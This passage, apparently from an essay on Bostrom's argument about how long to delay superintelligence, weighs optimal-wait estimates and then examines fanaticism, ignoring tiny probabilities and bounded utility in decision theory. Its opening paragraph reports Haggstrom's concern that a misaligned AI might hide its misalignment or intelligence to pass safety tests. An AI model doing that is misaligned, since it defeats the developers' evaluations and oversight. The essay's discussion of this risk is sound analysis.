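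The weak point is the assumption that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might hide its misalignment or its intelligence. He sees growing evidence that today's systems are beginning to show the awareness of their situation needed to do this. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, developers would learn nothing from a pass. Bostrom points out that tests are also useless if developers intend to launch whatever the results.

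A developer with a lead over its rivals could also pause briefly for testing without waiting for a law or a treaty, and the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. Bostrom considers this relatively attractive because it avoids many of the ways a government ban could backfire. He also says that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so one company acting alone might not be able to pause for even the 1.3 years.

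### Other routes to longer life

Several commenters objected that superintelligence is not the only way to live longer, since ordinary medical research might slow ageing within a few decades, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems. Bostrom accepts that this would make a big difference. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, because most of them could then expect to be alive when it came.

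One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he examines the pace of safety research in great detail. The complaint seems right. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

A partial success would also lengthen the best wait. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, halving the death rate from 0.77 percent would extend the wait from 8.5 years to 12. Medical research by existing AI systems during a pause could therefore justify a longer pause.

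Other commenters asked about preserving people's brains after death so that a later civilization could revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods are good enough, but hardly anybody uses them. Preservation can therefore do little to reduce the harm from delay unless far more people use it.

### How quickly AI would cut deaths

The running example assumes that AI would end death from disease at once, but new drugs need trials and then have to reach billions of people. This lag doesn't make the death toll from a delay much lower than critics fear, because it applies whenever AI is launched. If treatments take ten years to arrive after any launch, launching three years later still means getting them three years later. In Bostrom's original 20 percent case, with his 2.5 percent death rate, adding a ten-year lag lengthens the best wait of 3.2 years by only about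 two weeks.

Limited access has a larger but still modest effect. Another commenter suggested that only billionaires might get the treatments. If the treatments reached one person in ten and everyone else lived a normal lifespan, the best wait would rise from 3.2 years to about 4.2. The few who benefited would gain so many years that their deaths would still make up most of the total. The wait would become very long only if almost nobody got the treatments.

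The best wait depends most on how much AI would extend people's lives. If AI raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be about 8 years, because each person who died during the delay would lose far less than if AI extended lives by much more.

### Young and old

Age groups also have conflicting interests, which an average doesn't show. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that everybody else hopes to get from AI. That person would lose almost nothing by waiting many years, but could lose six decades of ordinary life if a launch failed. But when the risk of a failed launch is 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, anyone whose yearly death rate is above about 5.7 percent does best with an immediate launch.

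One commenter complained that the paper takes the viewpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. This is unfair to Bostrom's intentions, since he counts everyone equally and discusses the conflict openly, but it is fairly accurate about his numbers. A yearly death rate of 2.5 percent is roughly that of an American in their early seventies, and applying it to the whole population assumes that everyone is as impatient as a person of that age.

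Once we correct the death rate, adding up years of life gives the 7.2-year wait in the 20 percent case. This total counts the interests of both old and young, and the resulting wait is too long for many sick people and too short for most healthy young adults. Someone who thinks the dying have a special claim to rescue could reasonably prefer an earlier date.

### What people want for their children

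Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that people want more than years of healthy life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents.

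That answer works for relatives who are already alive, but not for a 25-year-old who hopes to have children or a grandmother who wants her family to continue after her. Both are alive now, and a catastrophe would frustrate their wishes even if nobody owed anything to the unborn.

A commenter recalculated the waits to see how much concern for future generations matters. When the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Mild concern for the future therefore makes the wait much longer, because people lose only a small share of an enormous gain by waiting somewhat longer than is best for them.

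People disagree about how strong this concern is. The commenter habryka thinks nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy until they died. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked most directly. Both can be true, since people can consider extinction terrible without considering it far worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

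Haggstrom takes a similar objection further. He thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also criticises the paper for ignoring consent. Finally, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which Bostrom can promote the bold claim that we should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows if we count only existing people.

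Replying to similar complaints posted under the paper, Bostrom said he does not think this is the right moral view all things considered. He considers it one part of a more plausible view, and thinks philosophers can learn something by studying the parts separately. This is a fair defence of the method but a weaker one of the writing, because he states without qualification that risky surgery is the appropriate analogy for building superintelligence, and a reader could easily take that as advice.

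Haggstrom's most alarming example is that Bostrom's models sometimes favour an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk. In the basic model, this happens only if safety research achieves nothing. If the research removed even a thousandth of the risk each year, the best wait would be 17 years.

### When present lives justify a wait

Most of these objections strengthen the case for waiting. Whether the lives of people alive now are enough to justify waiting depends on how large the risk is and how quickly safety work reduces it. The table shows how much of the remaining risk a year of safety work must remove for any wait to be worthwhile, counting all years of life equally.

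| Risk of launching today | Needed at a death rate of 2.5% | Needed at the current death rate of 0.77% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% |
| 5% | 37% | 12% |
| 20% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Greenblatt guesses that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less would halve the risk, which means removing at least 13 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 20 percent, that reduction justifies waiting at either death rate. If the risk is 5 percent, it barely justifies waiting at the current death rate and falls far short at Bostrom's. Barnett puts the risk at 4 percent and expects little from a pause, so he can reject waiting without misjudging the value of present lives.

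None of the waits in the 20 percent case relies on a tiny probability. Over the 7.2 years, the risk falls by 16 percentage points. Even the last month of waiting, after most of the work is done, lowers it by about one in 1,300. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a million and gave no weight to people not yet born could still want to wait.

The same reasoning gives little support to a permanent ban. In Bostrom's basic model, once safety research stops making progress, people alive today gain nothing by waiting longer unless a launch would be at least 97 percent likely to kill them. With a 3 percent discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, that threshold falls to 44 percent.

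## The arguments for and against giving tiny probabilities unlimited weight

Arguments for slowing AI that count only present lives, or those of a few later generations too, do not depend on fanaticism. The argument from an enormous future sometimes does, for example when it relies on a one in a billion billion chance of a future with 10^52 lives. Critics treat this dependence as a fatal flaw, but philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake.

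Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were one in 10^100.

Wilkinson accepts this conclusion because the alternatives seem worse, and he distrusts the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict someone when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a one in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason not to dismiss a one-percentage-point cut in extinction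 risk as negligible. They are weaker evidence against ignoring a probability of one in 10^100, which could be reasonable even if ignoring the one-point cut is a mistake.

### A series of good trades

The main argument for fanaticism begins with a trade that almost anyone would accept. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which makes the prize ten times as long and its probability 0.1 percent smaller.

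| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | about 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. By offering more trades, the devil can make the person's final chance of survival as small as he likes. The argument also works if the prizes are lives saved.

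We can respond in only three ways. We can prefer the last ticket to the first, which is fanaticism. We can refuse one of the trades, however large the devil makes the next prize. Or we can deny that betterness is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three hard to accept.

Someone who already has a good chance of living for 10^693 years might not care about living ten times longer, so refusing a trade may not seem so bad. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism. But a second argument from Beckstead and Thomas makes refusing look worse. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. Somebody offers to change it so that 99 percent of wins save 10,000 people and the other 1 percent save 999. This is clearly better. The next change raises the usual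 prize to 100,000 people and lowers the rare one to 998.

After 1,000 such changes, the rare prize saves nobody, and the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 people. Anyone who thinks this is no better than a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people must reject at least one of the changes. That means refusing to make the prize ten times as large in 99 percent of wins because it would save one fewer person in the other 1 percent. Beckstead and Thomas can construct a similar series for any point at which someone refuses the devil's offer.

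Wilkinson adds a dilemma. Suppose you would save 1,000 people for certain rather than take a one in a million chance of saving any number, however large. If you would take the gamble when the alternative is saving just one person, then multiplying the numbers of people saved by 1,000 can reverse your preference, although every life is worth the same as before. If you would refuse the gamble even for the sake of one person, or any benefit at all, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where the slightly higher chance of a trivial benefit is at least as good as the slightly lower chance of saving any number of people. The first consequence seems tolerable, because many people think it reasonable to be more cautious when more is at stake, but the second is much harder to defend.

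### Lives in ancient Egypt

Rejecting fanaticism can also make our choices depend on people we cannot affect. Suppose someone ignores any outcome with a probability below 100 in a million, and judges outcomes by how many happy people the whole universe contains. There is a 99 in a million chance that a certain physical theory is true, and if it is, a distant galaxy contains a million happy people. This person has two options:

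- Option A creates a trillion happy people here if the theory is true.
- Option B creates a million happy people here if a rival theory is true, which has a probability of 2 in a million.

Option A is about 50 times as likely to succeed as option B and would create a million times as many people. But B raises the chance that the universe contains at least a million happy people to 101 in a million, which is just high enough for the rule to count it. A leaves that chance at 99 in a million, so this person ignores the trillion people A might create and chooses B. If the galaxy were certain to be empty, the rule would give no reason to prefer B. Beckstead and Thomas argue that everyone who refuses one of the devil's trades faces some case like this.

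Wilkinson uses ancient Egyptians as the unaffected people. Philosophers first used this example to criticise the view that we should maximise average well-being. On that view, whether to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Some ways of rejecting fanaticism have the same problem. If extra lives count for less in our decisions as the total number grows, then whether we should delay AI could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt.

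Other ways of rejecting fanaticism avoid this, but Wilkinson argues that they still make our choices depend on how uncertain we are about the past. In his example, we are unsure what happened in the ancient Indus Valley. With the right kind of uncertainty, a long shot can be at least as likely as a safe bet to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Nearly every decision theory then favours the long shot. But someone who rejects fanaticism also knows that if they learned exactly what happened there, whatever it was, they would no longer judge the long shot better. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to hold a judgement that you know you would give up if you learned more.

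One of Tarsney's examples makes this kind of dependence seem less absurd. In it, a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two kinds of starship. The first works only if a certain theory of physics is true, and the second works only if a rival, equally likely theory is true. Under the first theory, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations, while under the second we are probably alone.

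Both designs give humanity a 50 percent chance of survival, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the second, because it works in the universe where our extinction would probably leave no intelligent life anywhere. This seems right, even though it makes our choice depend on civilizations we will never meet. But while the example gives us reason to care whether any civilization survives, it gives us much less reason to let the number of happy Egyptians affect whether we delay AI.

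### A gamble that is better than all its prizes

The main argument against fanaticism uses the St Petersburg gamble, a puzzle from the eighteenth century. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If this happens on the first toss, the gamble saves two people. If it happens on the second, it saves four, on the third eight, and so on. The expected number of people saved is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

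which is infinite. Somebody who maximises expected value therefore prefers the gamble to saving any particular number of people for certain, although the gamble itself always saves some particular number. They prefer it to every result it could have.

Other fanatics face the same problem. Fanaticism implies that for any prize, there is a second prize so good that a 1 in 2 chance of it is better than getting the first for certain. There is also a third prize so good that a 1 in 4 chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances at once is better than any prize it could yield.

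Tarsney shows that this can lead a fanatic to make a choice that is certain to turn out worse than it needed to. A blue coin decides the first two gambles in the table, and a green coin decides the third. Each number is how many people are saved.

| Gamble | Tails on first toss | Tails on second toss | Tails on third toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Plus | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Blue | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Green | 2 | 4 | 8 |

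Blue Plus saves exactly twice as many people as Blue, however the blue coin lands. But anyone who chooses Blue Plus will see the result and can then swap it for Green. A fanatic who maximises expected value will always swap, because the Green gamble is better than any fixed number of lives. So choosing Blue Plus effectively means getting Green, which is worse than Blue. A fanatic who foresees this will choose Blue, and so save half as many people as they could have by choosing Blue Plus and refusing to swap.

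The fanatic could resolve in advance to refuse the swap, but they would still think Green was better when the offer came, and it is unclear why they should follow an earlier plan against that judgement. Tarsney thinks a better reply is that rationality cannot protect anyone from every loss of this kind when there are infinitely many possible prizes. This reply is respectable, but it means accepting that a perfectly rational person could knowingly save half as many people as they could have.

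The trap requires prizes that grow without end, so a person can escape it by maximising the expected number of lives only up to some ceiling, however high. Tarsney mentions Graham's number, which is vastly larger than 10^52, as a number a rational person could use to set the ceiling. Somebody with a ceiling that high would reason about AI just as a fanatic does. The St Petersburg gamble is therefore a good reason not to give tiny probabilities unlimited weight, but it does not show that betting on a future with 10^52 lives is irrational.

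### Why complete anti-fanaticism fails

Many anti-fanatics want a rule that, in all extreme tradeoffs, favors a large enough certain improvement over a small enough shift in probability. Tarsney shows that anyone who follows this rule will end up with circular preferences, for example preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose an anti-fanatic always prefers saving 1,000 more people for certain to moving a one in a million probability from a bad outcome to a good one. They hold a lottery with a million equally likely tickets, each of which saves a billion people if it wins. Someone offers to save 1,000 more people whichever ticket wins, in exchange for one ticket saving a billion fewer. The anti-fanatic accepts, because that ticket has only a one in a million chance of winning. They then accept the same offer for a second ticket, and a third.

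After a million trades, each ticket has gained 1,000 lives a million times and lost a billion lives once, so the lottery is exactly as it was at the start, even though the anti-fanatic considered every trade an improvement. Someone who maximises expected value would have been indifferent to every trade, because a one in a million chance of losing a billion lives cancels out a certain gain of 1,000.

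Tarsney concludes that we should reject complete anti-fanaticism because the argument against it needs only very weak assumptions, mainly that a rational person's preferences do not run in a circle and that it is always possible to make the world a little better. He admits that an anti-fanatic's circle of preferences can be very long, so exploiting it could take about a million trades.

But such a rule could do harm long before anyone completed the circle. Suppose a government accepts a one in a million increase in extinction risk whenever doing so saves 1,000 people for certain. After 200,000 decisions, it would have saved 200 million people and raised the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points. Counting only people now alive, that added risk is an expected loss of 1.64 billion lives.

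### The range of reasonable attitudes

Tarsney thinks full fanaticism and complete anti-fanaticism are both irrational, but that rationality permits many attitudes in between. A person may rationally cap utility at almost any level. They may also have no settled preference about some extreme tradeoffs, as long as their plans don't combine to give them a worse prospect than they could have had. Such a person could follow expected value in every choice they expect to face without deciding in advance where they would stop following it.

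On Tarsney's view, a rational person can come closer to fanaticism than to its opposite. They can agree with an expected value maximiser about any finite list of options with finite expected values, because the traps for fanatics involve infinitely many outcomes. But they can't always agree with a complete anti-fanatic, whose preferences can be circular even when the list is finite.

On this view, a person could rationally either accept or refuse a delay to AI with significant downsides for a one in 10^20 chance of a vast future. Tarsney acknowledges that this may seem to offer too little guidance, but he argues that uncertainty about the rest of the universe greatly narrows the range of reasonable choices in practice.

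In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) is unsure whether fanaticism is true and is unpersuaded by two arguments for it, one about distant galaxies and one about the Indus Valley. Both rely on principles that seem obvious but conflict with fanaticism when applied to St Petersburg gambles.

The Indus Valley argument assumes that you should not consider one option better than another if you would not consider it better no matter what you learned. A fanatic breaks this rule too, because they prefer the Blue gamble to Green but know that they will no longer prefer it once they see Blue's result, whatever it is. If breaking the rule makes anti-fanaticism absurd, fanaticism should be absurd for the same reason.

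The galaxy argument assumes that lives we cannot affect should make no difference to our choices. Russell tests this assumption with a St Petersburg gamble, W, which saves 2, 4, 8 or more people, and two others, X and Y, which have the same odds but save one person fewer at each step. W is better than either X or Y. If distant lives make no difference, then playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

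But we can link the gambles by flipping an extra coin. If it lands heads, X saves one person and Y saves twice as many people as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. X and Y each keep the same odds, but together they now always save as many people as two copies of W. The principle therefore implies that this total is better than itself.

A fanatic can avoid these contradictions by applying the principles only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principles still support fanaticism, but Russell doubts that we have much reason to believe them once the general ones have failed. Russell also thinks every consistent view is very strange. An argument for slowing AI is therefore seriously weakened, though not refuted, if it needs fanaticism, and an objection to slowing AI is weakened at least as much if it needs complete anti-fanaticism.

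### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who first posed the St Petersburg puzzle, suggested this in a 1714 letter. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that we should ignore such probabilities however much is at stake.

People who favour this rule disagree widely about where to set the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set it at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day, because he thought such a man did not worry about it. Monton's threshold is about 200 billion times smaller, at about one in two quadrillion, which is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row.

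The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a rule that lets us ignore tiny probabilities. He argues that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so any reasonable decision rule must allow a margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we should also be allowed to ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin of error. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually everything.

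Smith also seems to prefer a flexible threshold, which can be set below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes. A person who set it that low would not ignore any outcome in a realistic choice about AI.

Monton argues instead that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who makes the same kind of bet many times, because the wins eventually make up for the losses. But no one lives long enough to win many bets at odds of one in a trillion. Wilkinson thinks this matters less in ethics, where countless people make separate bets and some of them will succeed. His reply is good for charities that fund thousands of unrelated projects but weaker for AI, because humanity may face the transition to superintelligence only once, and if slowing down does not work, all the campaigners who bet on it lose together.

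#### How finely we divide the outcomes

The simplest version of the rule ignores every outcome with a probability below the threshold, so its recommendations depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas point out that we can treat ten years of happy life as one outcome or as a huge number of slightly different ones, each very unlikely. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) makes a similar objection to ignoring unlikely possibilities.

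The running example shows the problem. A 20 percent risk of catastrophe is 2,000 times Buffon's threshold. But if we divide it into 2,001 equally likely disasters, with different causes and dates, each has a probability of slightly less than 1 in 10,000. Somebody who ignored each of them would ignore the whole 20 percent. They could also ignore the 80 percent chance of a good outcome by dividing it in the same way.

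Yoaav Isaacs objects that ignoring small probabilities also conflicts with dominance, the principle that we should prefer an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. Suppose two safety plans are identical, except that one has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving a billion more people. A person who uses Buffon's threshold has no reason to prefer the better plan. They could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but this would not help if the better plan cost one cent more, because the plans would no longer be tied.

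#### Trimming the tails

Tail discounting is a better version of the rule. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. Dividing a catastrophe into thousands of similar disasters makes no difference, because they all stay near the bottom of the ranking and their probabilities still add up to 20 percent.

But the cut-off is still sharp. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a person would accept the devil's first 9,205 trades and refuse the next. Their ticket would then have about a 99.99 percent chance of failing, so the rule would hardly have protected them from long shots. Beckstead and Thomas add that, near the threshold, a tiny difference in probability can matter more than any difference in the number of lives saved.

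According to the summary of Kosonen's paper, ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging. But Kosonen has also argued that tail discounting leaves them open to a different kind of exploitation. For example, suppose you have a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking charge of a rescue. If you do, you can save one person for certain or take a 1 in 100 chance of saving a million. Before you know whether you'll be in charge, the gamble has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, so with Buffon's threshold you ignore it and would pay a small fee to commit yourself to the certain rescue. But if you do take charge, the gamble's chance of success rises to 1 in 100, which is above the threshold. You would then pay a second fee to cancel the commitment, so you would have paid two fees and gained nothing.

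Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like a fanatic's or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help. The choice about slowing AI illustrates the first problem. If a slowdown lowers a 20 percent risk of catastrophe by only one in 10^20, both survival and catastrophe are still likely, so tail discounting ignores neither. If survival would probably lead to a large enough future, tail discounting recommends the slowdown, just as expected value does. To avoid this, we would have to ignore small changes in probability as well as unlikely outcomes, and a person who always does that can end up with circular preferences, like the anti-fanatic with a million tickets.

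### What the rule does to the case for slowing

How much of the case for slowing AI remains depends on whether we ignore unlikely outcomes or small changes in probability. The table gives the probability of the outcome and the change in probability for several earlier examples. It also adds an example from Bentham's Bulldog, which Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that the number of happy minds might grow exponentially with the energy available, and argues that this possibility would dominate the expected value calculation even if its probability were one in a trillion.

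| Example | Chance of the outcome at stake | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|
| A slowdown cuts the risk of catastrophe by one point | 20% | 1 in 100 |
| A campaigner makes a ten-point cut one in ten million more likely | 20% | 1 in 100 million |
| A donor gives $10,000 to AI safety | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| A one-point cut protects a future with odds of one in a trillion | About 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |
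| A one-point cut protects a future with odds of one in a billion billion | About 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^20 |

Ignoring unlikely outcomes undermines only the arguments that rely on a very unlikely future. Buffon's threshold rules out both of the vast futures in the table. Monton's rules out the second but not the first, so even a committed opponent of fanaticism might have to take Bentham's Bulldog's speculation seriously. Someone who ignores both futures can still want to slow AI for the sake of smaller, more likely ones, which replaces the enormous-future argument with the moderate-future argument. The campaigner's and the donor's arguments are unaffected, because the catastrophe they hope to prevent is likely enough to count.

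If we ignore small changes in probability instead, Buffon's threshold also rules out the campaigner's and the donor's reasons to act, but Monton's does not. Bostrom makes claims about cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, which is below Buffon's threshold but above Monton's, and by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is below both.

Even on Tarsney's much less extreme estimate of the odds of a vast future, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is a borderline case, because it raises those odds by about one in 10,000, which is Buffon's threshold. A ten-point cut would be well above that threshold.

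The present-lives, moderate-future and wait-and-test arguments still hold under either version of the rule when a delay cuts the risk by whole percentage points. The consent argument is against imposing a 20 percent risk of death, which is also far too large to ignore. The case for a very short delay is weaker. If later generations matter ten times as much as the present one, a 14-day wait is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by about 1 in 43,000, but a person who ignores all changes smaller than 1 in 10,000 would see no benefit in it.

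Opponents of delay have a similar problem. In the running example, the average person has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of dying on any day of a delay, less than a quarter of Buffon's threshold. If people ignored risks that small to their own lives and decided one day at a time, they would never see any harm in waiting another day.

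## Bounded utility

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to cap utility, as the rescue example showed. Most versions of bounded utility also include a floor for bad outcomes.

If utility is capped, the expected utility of a long shot is at most its chance of success times the cap. If the cap is 1,000 times the utility of a sure good, no prize can justify giving up that good for less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. A smaller chance can still justify a small enough sacrifice.

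Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply a cap on utility. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then a small enough chance of X, with Z otherwise, is worse than Y. Without a cap, we can construct a St Petersburg gamble with infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing it, however small, also has infinite expected utility and is therefore better than every ordinary outcome, which violates continuity. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore has a cap, though it may be too high to affect any real choice.

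The axioms do not specify what the cap applies to. A cap on the total value of the world weakens the argument for slowing AI that appeals to an enormous future, while a cap on the value of each person's life weakens the case for developing AI quickly.

### A cap on the value of the world

In the running example, 8.3 percent of the people now alive would die during the ten-year delay. Suppose the lives that everyone now alive would lead after AI goes well have a total value of 1, and a vast future adds a million. Utility equals value up to a cap of 11, and a catastrophe has a utility of 0.

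Suppose first that a vast future always follows if AI goes well. Going fast gives an 80 percent chance of reaching the cap of 11, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. If AI goes well after a delay, the deaths lower the value of the future by 0.083 out of a million, so it is still far above the cap. A delay that cuts the risk by Δ therefore has an expected utility of (0.8 + Δ) × 11, which exceeds 8.8 for any Δ above zero.

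Now suppose that a vast future follows only 1 percent of the time when AI goes well, and that otherwise nobody comes after the present generation. The expected utilities are:

- Going fast: 0.8 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11) = 0.88
- Delaying: (0.8 + Δ) × (0.99 × 0.917 + 0.01 × 11) = (0.8 + Δ) × 1.018

These are equal when Δ is about 0.065, so the break-even reduction is about 6.5 percentage points. Without a cap, the break-even reduction would be about 0.0007 points, because a 1 percent chance of a million has an expected value of 10,000. Making the vast future a billion times larger would shrink the uncapped figure further but leave the capped figure unchanged.

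The table gives the break-even reduction, in percentage points, for other probabilities of a vast future. The last column instead caps the value of later generations at 10 and counts present people in full.

| Chance of a vast future if AI goes well | No cap | Cap of 11 on the total | Cap of 10 on later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 0.00066 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 0.000066 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
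| 50% | 0.000013 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0.0000066 | 0 | 0.61 |

So a cap on the total defeats the enormous-future argument only if a vast future is unlikely even when AI goes well. Under the cap, a one in a billion billion chance of 10^52 lives adds almost nothing to expected utility, because those lives count for only 11. But someone who thinks a vast future is more than about 34 percent likely if AI goes well should accept a decade of delay to cut risk by one percentage point, the trade that Barnett rejects.

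### Whether the deaths can drop out

In the bottom row of the table, 680 million people die during the delay and their deaths have no effect on the choice, which is hard to accept. Even a person who maximises expected value without a cap would accept the delay only if it cut the risk by at least one in 15 million, but a person with a cap on total value would accept it for a cut of one in 10^20. If AI were certain to go well at either speed, the person with the cap would be indifferent between going fast and a delay in which 680 million people die.

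A smoother cap solves the last problem. Suppose an outcome with value V has a utility of 11V/(V + 11), which approaches 11 as V grows but never reaches it. Fewer deaths are then always better if nothing else changes. But differences in utility near the cap are tiny, so a delay that leads to 680 million deaths is still worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one in 1.4 trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Here the gain is the survival of 680 million people. Bounded utility prevents fanaticism about long shots, but when a vast future is likely, someone with bounded utility can give up more than a fanatic would for a tiny cut in risk.

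A defender could correctly reply that utility only measures how much an outcome counts in a risky choice, so a person with capped utility can still believe that 680 million deaths are terrible. But they would choose the delay anyway.

If only the value of later generations is capped, the deaths count again. When a vast future is certain to follow success, the break-even reduction is 0.61 points, the same as in the moderate-future argument with M = 10. The drawback is that people count for less merely because they are born later. Once the value of later generations has reached its cap, a disaster that killed 680 million people in the year 2300 would not matter at all to someone choosing today. Someone alive in 2300 with the same kind of cap would care about it a great deal, so the two would disagree about whether to prevent it.

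We could avoid this by capping the difference between two options, whoever the difference affects. If AI goes well at either speed, delay is worse by 0.083. If AI goes well only with a delay, delay is better by about a million, which we cap at 11. If a vast future is certain to follow success, delay breaks even when it raises the chance that AI goes well by 0.8 × 0.083/11, or about 0.6 percentage points.

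Capping differences can lead to circular preferences. Suppose three rescue plans save different numbers of people depending on the weather, and each kind of weather is equally likely.

| Plan | Calm | Rain | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 million | 1 million | 0 |
| B | 1 million | 0 | 2 million |
| C | 0 | 2 million | 1 million |

If no difference can count for more than a million lives, plan A is better than plan B. Plan A saves a million more people than B in calm weather and in rain. It saves two million fewer in a storm, but that loss counts as only one million. By the same reasoning, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

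The cap on later generations seems the least bad of these for decisions about AI. It gives weight to the deaths and avoids circular preferences, although it is unfair to people not yet born.

### A cap on the value of one life

Capping the value of later generations does not limit how much the lives of people alive today can count, and AI might make those lives extremely long. Bostrom compares 40 more years of life without superintelligence to 1,400 with it. In that case, the highest tolerable risk of death from superintelligence is 97 percent, and longer lives would push it closer to 100.

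A cap on the value of a life prevents this. Suppose that y more years of life have a utility of 1 − e^(−y/50). Forty years then have a utility of 0.55, a hundred years have 0.86, and 1,400 years have almost 1. Launching to gain 1,400 years is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 55 percent, so the tolerable risk falls from 97 percent to 45 percent. Extending lives to a million years would not raise the tolerable risk above 45 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cap would lower the tolerable risk from 33 percent to 21 percent.

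Someone with this utility function would refuse to bet their remaining 40 years on a coin toss for 1,400 years. That preference seems reasonable and is probably common.

Bostrom also considers a function on which extra years count for less but utility has no cap. A number called the curvature sets how quickly extra years lose importance. At zero, every year counts equally, and above 1, utility has an upper limit. Bostrom uses 0.26, so y years count as y^0.74. This lowers the tolerable risk only from 97 percent to 93 percent. If AI offered a million years of life, about a one in 1,800 chance of success would be enough, so a person with this function is still fanatical about their own survival.

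The 45 percent figure is based on lifespans of exactly 40 and 1,400 years, but real lifespans vary. If people die at a constant yearly rate, as in Bostrom's model, the tolerable risk is 54 percent. In that model, this particular cap has exactly the same effect as a discount rate of 2 percent a year, so it is easy to calculate how long people should wait.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rate, capping utility raises the best wait from eight months to two years. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the cap raises the best wait only from 3.2 years to about three and a half. The cap is therefore more useful for showing that an extremely dangerous launch is a bad idea than for deciding how long to delay a fairly safe one.

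Capping the value of each life does not weaken the argument from an enormous future, because the number of lives can still grow without limit. A person who caps the value of each life but not the total loses much of the case for speed while keeping the whole case for slowing. Someone who caps only the total keeps a strong case for speed as long as the value of present people's lives is well below the cap.

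### A cap on the value of a year

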